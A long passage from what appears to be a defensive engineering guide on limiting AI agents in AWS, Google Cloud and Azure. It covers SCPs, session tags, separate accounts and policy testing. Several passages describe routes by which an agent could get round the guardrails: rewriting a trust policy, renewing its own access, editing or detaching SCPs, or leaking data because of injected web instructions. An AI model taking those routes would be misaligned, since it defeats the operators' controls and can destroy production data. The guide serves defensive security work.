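If the retailer replaces the Bool line in its SCP with this condition, AWS refuses a tagged session's request to delete orders-db. Unlike a session policy, the tag doesn't limit the session by itself and has an effect only when another policy checks for it.

The program that assumes the role chooses the tags, so the retailer has to trust that nobody has altered its MCP server. It can reduce this dependence with the role's trust policy. AWS's *Pass session tags in AWS STS* shows how a trust policy can require particular tags and restrict their values. For a role called agent-repair, the retailer could write:

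```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/mcp-server" },
  "Action": ["sts:AssumeRole", "sts:TagSession"],
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "aws:RequestTag/AccessType": "AI" }
  }
}
```

The second action lets the server attach tags. If the server leaves out the tag or sets a different value, AWS doesn't let it assume agent-repair, so every session of the role has the marker. People can't switch to this role in the AWS console because the console can't pass session tags.

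Two details of how AWS handles tags can undo this design:

- A session tag replaces a tag of the same name on the role itself. Tagging the role with AccessType: AI is not enough if a caller may choose its own session tags.
- AWS doesn't pass session tags on when a session assumes another role, unless the caller has set them as transitive. The retailer's server should do so, and the trust policy can require it.

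CloudTrail records the tags when the server assumes the role. To trace a later request, an investigator has to match its session name to that entry.

### Marking a single agent session

Since 9 July 2026, engineers have also been able to connect an agent to AWS MCP Server through OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorize an application without giving it their credentials. The engineer signs in to AWS in a browser and approves the agent, which receives a token that lasts an hour. The token contains encrypted AWS credentials that the agent's software can't read, according to AWS's *OAuth 2.1 authentication for AWS MCP Server*.

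This doesn't narrow the agent's permissions. When Classmethod (2026) tried the feature with Kiro, the agent operated with the permissions of the engineer's role. But AWS adds a key called aws:SignInSessionArn, which identifies the sign-in session, to requests made with the token.

The key is useful when an agent has started deleting things. An administrator can revoke the agent's ability to renew its token, but the current token keeps working for up to an hour. To stop the agent at once, AWS suggests a policy that denies all requests from the affected session. AWS can reuse a sign-in session the engineer already has open, so the retailer should test whether the policy also cuts off the engineer.

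The company can also decide which agents may connect by allowing only approved applications to obtain tokens. Only agents that AWS has approved can register automatically.

Agents that run on laptops without using an MCP server need another kind of marker. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, describes one that appears in CloudTrail logs. The company's identity provider, the system through which employees sign in, records in each login token whether a person or an agent is using it, and which agent session it belongs to. AWS then copies this information into the log. To detect the agent, Steele relies on identifiers that tools such as Claude Code and Codex leave in the environment of the programs they start. Steele argues that this works because agents are generally not malicious and don't hide what they are. That is a reasonable basis for finding out later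 which agent deleted a bucket, but it is weaker than a marker that AWS sets itself when the aim is to enforce a rule that protects orders-db.

AWS's preview of IAM for agents may eventually make some of these markers unnecessary. 林 reports that AWS compares a program's actual environment with a template before issuing the agent's credential, so the agent doesn't simply declare its identity. The preview supports EKS and two parts of AgentCore, AWS's hosting service for agents, but 林's report doesn't list developers' laptops. KBY Technologies said on 2 December that it was still unclear how the new identities would relate to existing roles and policies, and advised treating any design that depends on them as provisional.

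### Google Cloud's rule for read-only tools

Google Cloud can check the tool an agent uses as well as the agent's permissions. When an agent calls a tool on one of Google's own MCP servers, it needs both the mcp.tools.call permission on the project and the permission for whatever the tool does. Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* explains that the call fails if either is missing.

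A deny policy can therefore block the tool call and leave the engineer's other permissions alone. A rule in Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* blocks every tool that isn't marked as read-only. It denies mcp.tools.call to all principals when this condition is true:

```
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

The second argument, `false`, is the value Google assumes if a tool has no such mark, so the rule blocks unmarked tools too. A missing value also causes a refusal in the faulty EKS policy, but this rule denies only tool calls, so it can't affect people who call Google Cloud directly.

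Suppose the retailer attaches the rule to shop-production. If the agent calls a Google tool to delete the orders-db database, Google blocks the call, even though the agent has the Owner role. The agent can still use database-deletion tools in shop-staging. It can also read customer data in production, because the rule allows read-only tools.

The mark describes the tool rather than the caller. Google runs these servers, so the agent cannot set the mark on its own request.

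The rule has several limits:

- It doesn't cover MCP servers that Google doesn't provide. If the agent uses another company's server to manage the database, the retailer has to rely on the underlying permissions.
- Google checks mcp.tools.call on a project, so these conditions can't control the MCP server for Resource Manager, the service that manages projects and folders. The retailer's deny policy on shop-production still matters here, because it forbids deleting the project by any route.
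- A condition can't combine the read-only mark with resource tags. The retailer can't write one rule for every project tagged "prod" and has to attach the rule to the right projects or folders instead.

### Agent identities and access policies in Google Cloud

If an agent has its own identity, the retailer can name that identity in a policy and doesn't need a marker. Google issues these identities, and other principals can't impersonate them. A deny policy could forbid every agent in the organization from deleting Cloud SQL databases without blocking engineers from doing so. It would apply to any request an agent makes under its own identity, whether or not an MCP server is involved.

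Hemrajani announced a further option, called Unified Access Policy, in April 2026 and described it as coming soon. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* now explains how to create these policies, called access policies for short. The overview doesn't label them as either in preview or generally available, so a company that needs full support should ask Google about their status.

An access policy controls which destinations an agent may reach and which tools it may use there. It takes effect at Agent Gateway, a checkpoint for traffic between agents and other systems. One policy can contain both allow and deny rules, and deny rules override allow rules. For example, the retailer could let its repair agent use tools that read the production database's settings but deny it any tool marked as destructive.

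Unlike the read-only rule, these policies can also cover other companies' MCP servers. But the marks on those servers' tools presumably come from whoever wrote or registered the tools, and Google calls the marks "hints". So for a server it doesn't control, the retailer should allow specific tools by name.

Hemrajani also said that access policies could require a person's approval for sensitive actions. The overview describes only allow and deny effects, so the retailer shouldn't plan on approvals until Google documents them.

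### Rules that should not depend on a marker

| Marker or identity | Who sets it | Can the caller forge it? | Requests it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two AWS MCP keys | AWS | No | Any that don't go through an AWS-managed MCP server |
| Session tag | The program that assumes the role | Yes, unless a trust policy fixes the value | Sessions that nobody tagged |
| Google's read-only mark | Google, for its own servers | No, because it belongs to the tool | Direct requests, other companies' servers and the Resource Manager server |
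| Google's agent identity | Google | No | Requests an agent makes under a person's account |

AWS documents this limit for its own keys, which cover only requests made through its MCP servers. An agent with general-purpose tools may also reach AWS directly. AWS recommends that companies have agents use MCP servers where possible and remove general-purpose tools from agents that don't need them. Narrow permissions, permission boundaries and SCPs without a marker condition apply whichever route a request takes.

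A rule that must always hold should therefore have no marker in its conditions. To make the rule against deleting orders-db always hold, the retailer should remove on-call-admin from the exemption and give engineers a separate role for retiring databases. Engineers should never configure an agent to use that role. A marker is good enough for a rule that can occasionally miss a request, such as one that stops agents from restarting orders-db, because a restart interrupts the shop for a few minutes but doesn't delete the orders.

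## Running agents in separate accounts

A rule written for agents doesn't cover requests that AWS can't recognize as coming from an agent. A separate account avoids that problem because it limits what a credential can reach, whoever uses it. Until now the retailer has kept orders-db and the staging copy together in the shop account, so one misassigned administrator role could reach both.

### Why an account is a boundary

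Within one account, a grant from either the identity's policy or the resource's policy is usually enough. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* explains that AWS evaluates a request between accounts twice, once in the principal's account and once in the resource's account, and allows it only if both evaluations allow it. In its example, a developer has a role that permits every action on the files in another account's bucket. The bucket's policy lets him read and write those files but doesn't mention deletion, so he can't delete them.

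The same double check stops an agent with AdministratorAccess, because that policy satisfies only the check in the agent's own account. Since orders-db has no resource policy, the agent would first have to assume a role in the shop account to delete it, and that role's trust policy would have to allow this.

AWS notes that this holds even for two accounts in the same OU. A shared account has no such default, so engineers have to build the separation themselves. cloudonaut's *Use multiple AWS accounts but keep it simple* lists some of the rules they would need: development servers may use only the development bucket, the development database may accept traffic only from those servers, and production needs a matching set. AWS lists relying on networks, tags or resource policies to separate environments within one account as a common mistake. Under the retailer's tag rule, for example, the agent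 could delete a snapshot of orders-db that lacked the production tag.

### An organization with a place for agents

The retailer now leaves orders-db in the shop account and creates two more accounts, shop-staging for the staging copy and agent-lab for agents. For each repair, it restores a snapshot of the staging copy into agent-lab. The agent works on the restored copy. An engineer then reviews the fix and applies it to shop-staging.

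AWS's *Basic organization* shows a similar tree, with one OU for sandboxes and another for production, test and development accounts. AWS also advises companies to group accounts by the controls they need, not by department. For the retailer, that could look like this:

| Level | Account | What its SCPs deny |
|---|---|---|
| Root | All member accounts | Leaving the organization, turning off logs, scheduling deletion of encryption keys |
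| Production OU | shop | Deleting or modifying production databases, except through orders-deploy; unapproved regions |
| Staging OU | shop-staging | Unapproved regions and large machines |
| Agents OU | agent-lab | Unapproved regions, large machines, quota increases, new network links to other accounts, and assuming roles in other accounts |

FullAWSAccess stays in place at every level. The Agents OU has no rule against deletion, because everything in agent-lab is disposable. AWS describes sandboxes as environments where people can use services that a company doesn't yet permit in production. Policies on an OU for agents can be just as permissive inside the account, but they should tightly restrict connections to other accounts.

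Detailed public descriptions of companies that isolate agents this way are scarce. The closest is *SCPs, RCPs, and a kill switch* by AWS Fundamentals, a small training company, which describes its own organization of three OUs and six member accounts. Much of this setup would restrain an agent, although it wasn't designed for that purpose. SCPs limit everyone to four regions, block expensive machine types and prevent tampering with CloudTrail. People sign in through a central service and the deployment software uses short-lived credentials, so an agent is less likely to find a permanent key. The company also blocks Bedrock, Amazon's own model service, in every account and would have to relax that rule to run agents on it.

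### What the administrator role can reach

The engineer makes the usual mistake of giving the agent an administrator role. The consequences depend on which account the role belongs to and whether production trusts that account. In the third case below, the shop account has a role called agent-diagnose that agents may assume to read production metrics, and the SCP on agent-lab has an exception for that role. The table leaves out the Production OU's rules on databases to isolate the effect of the accounts.

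| What the agent tries to do | Everything in the shop account | Agent in agent-lab, no trust | Agent in agent-lab, with agent-diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete its working copy of the database | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Delete orders-db or its backups | Succeeds | Refused | Refused |
| Give itself a new role in production | Succeeds | Refused | Refused |
| Use up the shop's quota for virtual machines | Succeeds | Can't affect it | Can't affect it |
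| Read production metrics | Succeeds | Refused | Succeeds |

The third case works in three steps:

1. The agent asks to assume agent-diagnose. AWS checks agent-lab, where the administrator policy allows the request and no SCP forbids it.
2. AWS checks the shop account, where the role's trust policy allows the request too. The agent receives a temporary credential for agent-diagnose.
3. The agent uses that credential to ask for the deletion of orders-db. The request now comes from a role in the shop account, so AWS ignores the administrator policy. Agent-diagnose allows only the reading of metrics, and AWS refuses.

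The agent's reach into production is therefore exactly the reach of that role:

```
reach = everything in agent-lab
        ∪ (what agent-diagnose allows ∩ the caps on the shop account)
```

If agent-diagnose had AdministratorAccess, the second line would cover the whole shop account, and the separate account would protect orders-db no better than a shared one. Permission to attach policies to roles could have the same effect, because the role could use it to make itself an administrator. AWS's ready-made ReadOnlyAccess policy can't delete anything, but it lets the agent read files in S3, including the nightly exports of customer orders. The retailer should write a short policy for agent-diagnose and put a permission boundary on the role, since a mistake in the role's permissions removes the protection that the separate account provides.

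### Who else can use the role

The retailer also has to decide whom agent-diagnose trusts. This trust policy names a single role in agent-lab:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/repair-agent" },
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole"
}
```

An agent with an administrator role in agent-lab can rewrite the trust policy of repair-agent, assume that role and use it to reach production. Token Security's *Secure cross account access is tricky* describes this route and concludes that one account in effect trusts the whole of the other. That is slightly overstated, because an SCP on the Agents OU can stop everyone in agent-lab from changing repair-agent. Without such an SCP, the conclusion holds, and the retailer should treat agent-diagnose as available to any agent in agent-lab.

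An SCP on agent-lab can also guard against trust that somebody in production grants by mistake:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "NotResource": [
    "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/*",
    "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-diagnose"
  ]
}
```

Agents can then assume only agent-diagnose and the roles in their own account. If an engineer later creates an administrator role in the shop account that trusts agent-lab, agents still can't assume it.

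This SCP doesn't cover resource policies. A bucket policy in the shop account can let agent-lab delete files without switching roles. IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS tool, finds roles and resources that principals outside a "zone of trust" can use. According to AWS's *Cross account resource access in IAM*, the zone can be an organization or an account. The retailer should choose the shop account, because a zone covering the whole organization would include agent-lab and leave its access out of the results.

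The management account needs particular care because an agent with administrator rights there can enter nearly every other account. When a company creates a member account through AWS Organizations, AWS normally adds an administrator role to it that trusts the management account, and the agent can use that role to get in.

### Routes around the boundary

An agent that can't enter the shop account may still be able to change what the deployment pipeline does there. The pipeline has its own production role and will delete orders-db if an approved template removes it. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* recommends blocking agents from pushing code directly to protected branches and requiring one approval after the security scans and another before production deployment. It also warns that one agent can open dozens of change requests in an afternoon, and that people who have to review everything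 start approving by reflex. The retailer could let routine changes through on automated checks and require a person's approval whenever a change would delete or replace a database.

An agent can reach production more directly through stored credentials. It may find a production key in a code repository, or a developer may give it a production role, which AWS reports does happen. In either case the request starts in the shop account, so agent-lab is not involved. The separation works only if agents run on machines that hold no production credentials.

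Linked networks expose the data plane. If the retailer has connected the private networks of agent-lab and the shop account, an agent with a database password can reach orders-db across the link. AWS's *Sandbox OU* says companies typically disconnect sandboxes from their internal networks. Where agents need a connection, AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* recommends separate networks with routes only for the traffic that must pass. It adds that the receiving system has to check who is calling, because a network rule doesn't establish that. For the retailer, this means different passwords in staging and production, and no route from agent-lab to orders-db.

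Copying data between accounts can also expose it. Engineers often restore a production snapshot in staging because real orders reveal faults that invented ones don't. An agent working on the copy can't damage the original, but it can disclose customers' names and addresses, for example by following instructions hidden in a web page. The retailer should replace personal details before the copy leaves the shop account. If the snapshot is encrypted, the retailer also has to give the receiving account permission to use the encryption key, and should withdraw that permission afterward.

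### Accounts that last for one task

If several agents share agent-lab, one can delete another's work or pick up a credential it left behind. The retailer could instead give each task its own account. Creating and closing an account every time is impractical, because AWS keeps a closed account suspended for 90 days and limits how many an organization can close in a month. A pool of reusable accounts works better:

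1. Trusted software picks an empty account in the Agents OU and restores the test database there.
2. It gives the agent a credential that expires when the task should be finished.
3. The agent does its work, with administrator rights if it needs them.
4. The software saves the proposed fix for review, ends the agent's access and deletes everything in the account.

The last step has to include roles, access keys and trust policies as well as databases, or one task's agent could leave a way into the next task's account. When the retailer adds an account to the pool, it starts at the organization's root, where the SCPs of the Agents OU don't apply. The software should move it into that OU before giving any agent access. AWS offers a ready-made system, Innovation Sandbox on AWS, for lending and recycling accounts.

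Agents might also leave something behind in a longer-lived account, which is a good reason to follow AWS's advice never to promote a sandbox account to production, and to rebuild a successful experiment from reviewed code instead.

### Budgets

An agent confined to its own account can still run up a bill. AWS Budgets tracks spending and can respond when spending passes a threshold. AWS Fundamentals gives its Sandbox OU a budget of $50 a month. When spending reaches 80 percent of that, or $40, AWS automatically attaches an SCP that denies further use.

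The company admits that this isn't a real-time cap, because the spending data arrives 8 to 12 hours late. An agent that starts machines costing $30 an hour could therefore spend $240 to $360 before the first of those charges appears. The SCP also blocks only new requests, so the retailer needs a second automatic action to shut down machines that are already running. Limits on machine types and quotas take effect at once, so they do more to reduce spending in the first few hours. Model charges need their own limits, and AWS announced new cost controls for Bedrock on 1 December 2026, as Kelly (2026) reported in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*.

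### What many accounts cost

AWS doesn't charge for accounts themselves, but each one adds work. Every account needs its own email address. Chariot Solutions' *Building Developer Sandboxes on AWS* suggests using variations on one group address, so that the company doesn't lose access to an account's mail when an employee leaves. Engineers have to set up logging, alerts and networks in each account. They also need roles to move between accounts, and someone must keep each role's permissions narrow.

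In return, AWS points out, each account has its own limits, throttling and bill. But the combined quota grows with each added account. If the region rule and the default quota allow 80 databases in one account, ten accounts allow 800.

For a company with one application and two engineers, three accounts are probably enough, one each for production, staging and agents. Separating production from everything else brings most of the benefit.

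### AWS projects with fixed policies

AWS has begun offering to run the organization for a limited number of customers. The customer creates "projects", each containing a single account in a region that AWS assigns. AWS also writes the SCPs and RCPs, which the customer can't change.

AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* contains the full text of these policies. They prevent anyone from closing the account, removing it from the organization, or altering the roles that AWS manages. They also block most work outside the assigned region and prevent outsiders from accessing 25 services, including S3 and Secrets Manager. An agent with full rights in the project can't remove these restrictions.

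None of the policies prevents the deletion of a database in the project's own region. The owner and every team member have administrator access within a project, and AWS says the owner can't limit which services a member uses. The mistake from the running example is effectively the default in a project. If the retailer kept orders-db in a project, an agent using a member's access could delete it. If deletion protection were on, the agent could turn it off first.

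The division into projects therefore matters more than the fixed policies. AWS suggests that one project can hold both the development and production environments of an application, which would put orders-db and its staging copy together again. The retailer should create a separate project for each environment. According to AWS, every project has its own credentials for AI coding tools, so an agent connected to the staging project has none for production. Access lasts 12 hours, but a command can renew it for up to 90 days without anyone's approval. An agent that can run commands on the engineer's machine could probably renew its own access.

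Projects can also have a monthly spend limit, with a minimum of $20. When spending reaches the limit, AWS pauses the project and stops everything in it. Optional controls act earlier:

| Time before the limit | What AWS does |
|---|---|
| About 7 days | Attaches SCPs that block new resources |
| About 5 days | Pauses idle virtual machines, databases and model endpoints |
| About 4 days | Pauses the most expensive active resources, which for a virtual machine means saving its disks and terminating it |

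These controls suit an agent's sandbox but could harm a shop. If an agent ran up costs in the project that holds orders-db, AWS would eventually take the shop offline and would permanently delete the project's data if nobody acted within 90 days. The SCPs for the first stage also deny restoring a database from a snapshot, but not deleting one. An agent could delete orders-db during that week, and the retailer couldn't restore it until AWS lifted the SCP, presumably after the owner raised the limit.

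To add its own rule against deleting databases, the retailer would have to activate what AWS calls advanced features. AWS then hands over the management account and control of the SCPs and RCPs, and removes all spend limits. The customer can't reverse the change. A company that needs more than the fixed policies becomes responsible for everything described in the earlier sections, and it should have its own SCPs ready before it switches.

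### Google Cloud projects and Azure subscriptions

Google Cloud projects and Azure subscriptions also separate resources, quotas and costs, but neither restricts access in quite the same way as an AWS account.

| | AWS account | Google Cloud project | Azure subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where an agent's identity belongs | One account | One project, for a service account or agent identity | The company's directory, which its subscriptions share |
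| What access from outside requires | Permission on both sides | A grant on the target | A grant on the target |
| Whether one grant can cover several | No, because OUs only cap access | Yes, on a folder or the organization | Yes, on a management group |

Separate projects didn't protect orders-db in the earlier Google Cloud example because the engineer made the agent an Owner of the folder above both projects, which made it an Owner of both (last row). An Owner role on an Azure management group likewise applies to every subscription below it. AWS doesn't let anyone grant a role on an OU, so this mistake can't happen there.

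In Google Cloud, the retailer can add the missing check on the agent's side with a principal access boundary that lists only the agents' project. It should also keep agents and production in different folders, so that a role granted on one folder doesn't apply to the other. In Azure, it can place agents' subscriptions under their own management group and give agents no role above it. A stricter option is a separate Azure tenant, which has its own directory of identities, but the retailer would then have to maintain two sets of users and policies.

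## Testing, rolling out and changing guardrails

A guardrail that covers every credential in an account also covers the software that runs the shop. Suppose a script uses a role called storage-job to enlarge the disk of orders-db whenever it is nearly full, and nobody thought to exempt that role from the SCP that lets only orders-deploy delete or modify production databases. When the retailer attaches the SCP, nothing seems to change. Six weeks later, during a sale, the disk is nearly full and AWS refuses the script's request to enlarge it. The disk then fills up, and the shop can't record new orders.

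### Two outages that began with a policy

Zoom seems to have had a similar problem that surfaced faster. In April 2023, Norbu (2023) asked on Zoom's community forum why colleagues could no longer join a client's meetings. Their error message showed that an explicit deny in an SCP had stopped Zoom's web software from querying a DynamoDB table. Security Boulevard's *How to protect yourself from ZOOM issue* (2023) repeats a Twitter user's claim that a misconfigured SCP caused a Zoom outage, but that is thin evidence for how the mistake happened, and the article promotes a product for checking SCPs. Meetings failed at once because AWS policies apply to every DynamoDB query. Since SQL queries to orders-db aren't subject to those policies, a similar mistake at the retailer could take longer to surface.

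Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a larger case. On 2 February, an automated job ran to turn off anonymous access to Microsoft's own storage accounts. Because of faulty data, the job included accounts that were deliberately public so that new virtual machines could download setup packages from them. Customers in many regions then couldn't create or scale virtual machines, and GitHub's automated jobs timed out.

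Microsoft had planned to apply the policy region by region, but a defect in its health checks let the error spread quickly. Engineers took more than three hours to stop the job. When they restored access, a backlog of work resumed all at once, and automatic retries overloaded an identity service in two regions. The incident lasted about 12 hours.

A staged rollout helps only if a bad result in one stage stops the next, and engineers need to rehearse the rollback. SCPs are easier to undo than Microsoft's policy, which changed existing settings. An SCP only blocks requests, so detaching it removes the block, but any work that failed in the meantime must be rerun.

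### Finding who uses an action

Before writing a Deny, the retailer should find out whose requests it would block. IAM's record of recently used services gives only a rough answer, because it covers whole services and, as Towards the Cloud points out, counts failed attempts too. AWS also suggests CloudTrail, which is more useful for a rule about a particular action. If the retailer stores its logs, it can search them with Athena, an AWS service that runs SQL queries on files:

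```
SELECT userIdentity.sessionContext.sessionIssuer.arn AS role,
       COUNT(*) AS calls,
       MAX(eventTime) AS latest
FROM cloudtrail_logs
WHERE eventName = 'ModifyDBInstance'
  AND requestParameters LIKE '%orders-db%'
GROUP BY userIdentity.sessionContext.sessionIssuer.arn
```

The results should include both orders-deploy and storage-job. CloudTrail's built-in history covers only 90 days, so the retailer needs stored logs to find a job that runs once a year. The retailer can then move the disk script into the deployment pipeline, or split the SCP so that storage-job may modify orders-db but not delete it.

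### Simulating the rule

The AWS IAM policy simulator predicts whether AWS would allow a request, without sending the request (AWS, *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*). AWS updated the simulator on 30 July 2026. *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features* (Akaike, 2026) reports that the simulator could already include SCPs but didn't evaluate their conditions correctly. It now does, and engineers can also test SCPs they haven't attached yet.

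Testing a draft SCP requires the command line or the API, according to AWS's *How to simulate policies*. The engineer supplies the planned SCPs for each level, starting at the root. Akaike tried this with a rule that denies everything outside Tokyo. The simulation returned an explicit deny for a request to Virginia and allowed one to Tokyo. The input had to include FullAWSAccess at each level, as in a real organization, or the Tokyo request would have failed too.

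For its database rule, the retailer could test ModifyDBInstance in four cases:

| Role that makes the request | Value of the env tag | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's administrator role | production | Explicit deny |
| The agent's administrator role | staging | Allowed |
| orders-deploy | production | Allowed |
| storage-job | production | Explicit deny, so the disk script would fail |

The simulator doesn't fill in the tag or the role's ARN, so the engineer has to enter both. If a value is missing, the simulator may return a denial that the live system wouldn't, and it doesn't show which missing value the SCP needed.

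A simulation only covers the cases someone enters. If the real database is tagged "Production" and an engineer enters "production", the simulator shows the request being denied even though the real database is unprotected. The simulator also leaves out RCPs, and AWS warns that the simulator's results can differ from live behavior when one role assumes another.

### Validation and automated reasoning

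According to AWS, IAM Access Analyzer checks a policy's text against IAM's grammar and AWS's recommended practices at no charge, and Towards the Cloud confirms that it accepts SCPs. This validation can catch a misspelled action name, but not a rule that uses the tag "prod" when the company's databases use "production". A policy drafted by a language model also needs further checks, because correct grammar doesn't show that the policy does what the engineer asked.

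Automated reasoning goes further by considering every possible request. AWS's system for this is Zelkova, which Access Analyzer uses for some of its checks. Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The user states a rule, and the solver searches for a request that the policy allows but the rule forbids.

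The retailer's SCP makes a small example. FullAWSAccess is present at every level, so the SCPs allow anything that the Deny statement doesn't match:

```
denied    = (action starts with "rds:Delete" or action = "rds:ModifyDBInstance")
            and tag = "production"
            and role ≠ orders-deploy

allowed   = not denied

forbidden = action = "rds:DeleteDBInstance"
            and database = orders-db
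            and role ≠ orders-deploy
```

The last formula is the retailer's rule that only orders-deploy may delete orders-db. The solver looks for a request that makes both "allowed" and "forbidden" true:

1. To be forbidden, the request must ask to delete orders-db and come from a role other than orders-deploy.
2. For such a request, the action and role already match the Deny. Only the tag remains, so "denied" is true only if the tag is "production".
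3. Any other tag makes the request both allowed and forbidden. The solver might return a request to delete orders-db when its tag is "Production".

The retailer can fix this by adding a second Deny statement that identifies orders-db by its ARN and has the same exemption for orders-deploy. Every forbidden request then matches a Deny, so no request can be both forbidden and allowed. The solver confirms this, which proves the rule for every role, region and tag without testing them one at a time.

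However, the proof covers only single requests. If the tag is wrong and the new statement denies only deletion, the renaming trick still works, because each of its two requests complies with the stated rule. The new statement therefore has to deny ModifyDBInstance too, and someone has to think to state a rule about it. A proof about AWS policies also doesn't cover SQL commands.

The retailer probably can't run this exact check on its SCP. Access Analyzer has a paid feature, custom policy checks, that lets customers test policies against their own rules. Towards the Cloud reports that AWS suggests using it for SCPs, although the feature's API lists only identity and resource policies. The retailer should still be able to use it on the policy behind agent-staging's permission boundary, because boundaries use the same format as identity policies.

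### Trying the rule in a test OU

AWS strongly recommends against attaching an untested SCP to the organization's root. It tells customers to create an OU for testing and move accounts into it one at a time or in small groups. An account moved outside its old OU no longer inherits that OU's SCPs. If the retailer tests with a production account, it should put the test OU inside the Production OU so that the account keeps its existing protection.

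The retailer could start with an empty account instead, but a trial without problems there might prove nothing, because the database rule applies only to resources with the production tag and an empty account has none. An engineer should create a disposable database with that tag, run copies of the pipeline and the disk script, and then try to delete the database from an administrator role. The exemption for orders-deploy contains the shop's account number, so the test version of the SCP needs the test account's number instead.

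Nobody should use orders-db itself for this test. Towards the Cloud gives a similar warning about the SCP that stops accounts from leaving the organization. If the SCP isn't attached where the engineer thinks it is, a live test will remove the account.

The engineer then searches CloudTrail for error messages that mention a service control policy. Towards the Cloud advises watching through a team's normal deployments and batch jobs before adding the next account, with production last. An empty result is encouraging but not conclusive:

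- Some services word their errors differently, and when several types of policy refuse a request, the message names only one.
- A query to DynamoDB is a data event, so a failure like Zoom's could be missing from the log unless the company has turned on logging for those events.
- The script that enlarges the disk may not run during the trial.

### Dry runs in Google Cloud, Azure and Kubernetes

An SCP starts blocking requests as soon as someone attaches it. The other systems have modes that record the requests a rule would block, without blocking them.

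| System | Trial mode | Where the results appear | What the trial can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Organization Policy | Dry run | Audit log, with the live result beside the dry-run result | Requests that nobody makes during the trial |
| Azure Policy | Audit effect | Compliance results | Deletions, because the check looks at a resource's settings |
| Kubernetes admission policy | Warn or Audit | A warning to the caller, or the cluster's audit log | Requests that nobody makes during the trial |

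The retailer could use Google's dry-run mode to test the constraint that blocks the Owner role. Google would log the engineer's attempt to make the agent an Owner, but the grant would still succeed. According to Google Cloud's *Test organization policies*, if a folder sets its own live policy for the same constraint, that policy replaces the inherited dry run in that folder, so the log may contain no violations even though the new rule would cause some. Only certain constraints support dry-run mode.

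Agent Gateway has its own dry-run mode, in which Google logs the agent traffic that a policy would block. Google Cloud's *IAM policies overview* recommends using this mode in a staging environment first. Once the log looks right, an administrator switches the gateway to enforcement.

For Azure, Microsoft's *Safe deployment of Azure Policy assignments* divides regions into tiers by importance. An administrator applies a rule with the audit effect to the least critical tier, checks the compliance results and application health, and adds the other tiers one by one. The administrator then goes through the tiers again with the deny effect. The instructions for this second pass are contradictory, because they start with Tier 0, which the page defines as the most critical, but their sample uses the region that earlier represented the least critical tier. The second pass should also start with the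 least critical tier, where a mistake does the least harm.

In Kubernetes, the binding sets the action for a failed check, and the options are Deny, Warn and Audit. If the binding for the retailer's namespace rule specified only Warn and Audit, the agent would receive a warning, but its request would still delete orders-production.

Dry runs therefore suit broad configuration rules, which ordinary work may break many times a day. They work poorly for a narrow rule against deleting production data. Legitimate deletions are rare, so the company would learn little from a dry run, and a mistaken deletion would still go through. The retailer should test such a rule on disposable data and then enforce it.

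### Who can change the guardrails

An agent doesn't need to defeat an SCP if it can change the organization around it:

| Permission | What the agent could do |
|---|---|
| organizations:UpdatePolicy | Remove the Deny from the SCP |
| organizations:DetachPolicy | Detach the SCP from an OU or account |
| organizations:MoveAccount | Move the shop account to an OU with weaker SCPs |
| organizations:RemoveAccountFromOrganization | Put the account outside every SCP |
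| organizations:DisablePolicyType | Switch off SCPs for the whole organization |

These permissions normally matter only in the management account. SCPs don't apply there, so the retailer has to restrict the permissions with IAM policies and permission boundaries. AWS also lets the management account delegate policy management to a member account. SCPs do apply to that account, so an SCP can deny these changes to every role except the guardrail team's.

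Many companies store their SCPs as code and apply them through a pipeline. If the same pipeline deploys the agents' work, an agent could submit one change that removes both the Deny and the database, and a reviewer in a hurry could approve it. The retailer should therefore keep its SCPs in a separate repository with a separate pipeline and role. Agents can propose changes to that repository, but a person who knows the policies has to approve them.

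Switching off the SCP policy type does the most damage, because someone then has to work out where each SCP was attached before reattaching it. The retailer should keep both the policies and their attachments in code, and set an alert for any use of DisablePolicyType.

An edit to an SCP takes effect everywhere the SCP is attached, so even a routine edit to a production policy skips the staged rollout. It is safer to write the new version as a separate SCP. To tighten a rule, the administrator attaches the new version to one target at a time and removes the old one after the trial. To loosen a rule, the administrator first attaches the new version everywhere, which changes nothing because the old Deny still applies, and then detaches the old version from one target at a time.

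Towards the Cloud also recommends an emergency identity in the management account, an exception that needs its own logging and a review after each use.

### What an agent receives when AWS refuses

AWS (2026) announced on 21 January that error messages would begin to include the ARN of the policy that explicitly denied a request. AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs* shows the new format. For the request to delete orders-db, the agent would receive something like this, on a single line:

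```
An error occurred (AccessDenied) when calling the DeleteDBInstance operation:
User: arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/Administrator/repair-42
is not authorized to perform: rds:DeleteDBInstance
on resource: arn:aws:rds:eu-central-1:111122223333:db:orders-db
with an explicit deny in a service control policy:
arn:aws:organizations::999988887777:policy/o-example/service_control_policy/p-example
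```

The second line shows that the agent has an administrator role, and the fourth shows that it picked the production database. An agent that compares these lines with its task has a good chance of noticing both mistakes. The last line identifies the policy, so an engineer doesn't have to search through every SCP that applies to the account.

The new message doesn't include the policy's contents or the reason for the rule. AWS includes the policy's ARN only when the request comes from the same account or organization as the policy, so a contractor's agent wouldn't receive it. The change is also reaching services gradually, and S3 began including the ARN on 13 August, according to Classmethod's *I Checked the Conditions Under Which the Policy ARN Is Displayed* (2026). Software that handles refusals should therefore work without the ARN. The retailer could give its agents a short list of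 policy identifiers, each with a plain explanation and a person to contact.

AWS's troubleshooting advice, written for people, is to open the SCP, find the Deny statement, remove it if it no longer applies, and try again. An agent with permission to edit SCPs could follow those steps exactly and delete orders-db.

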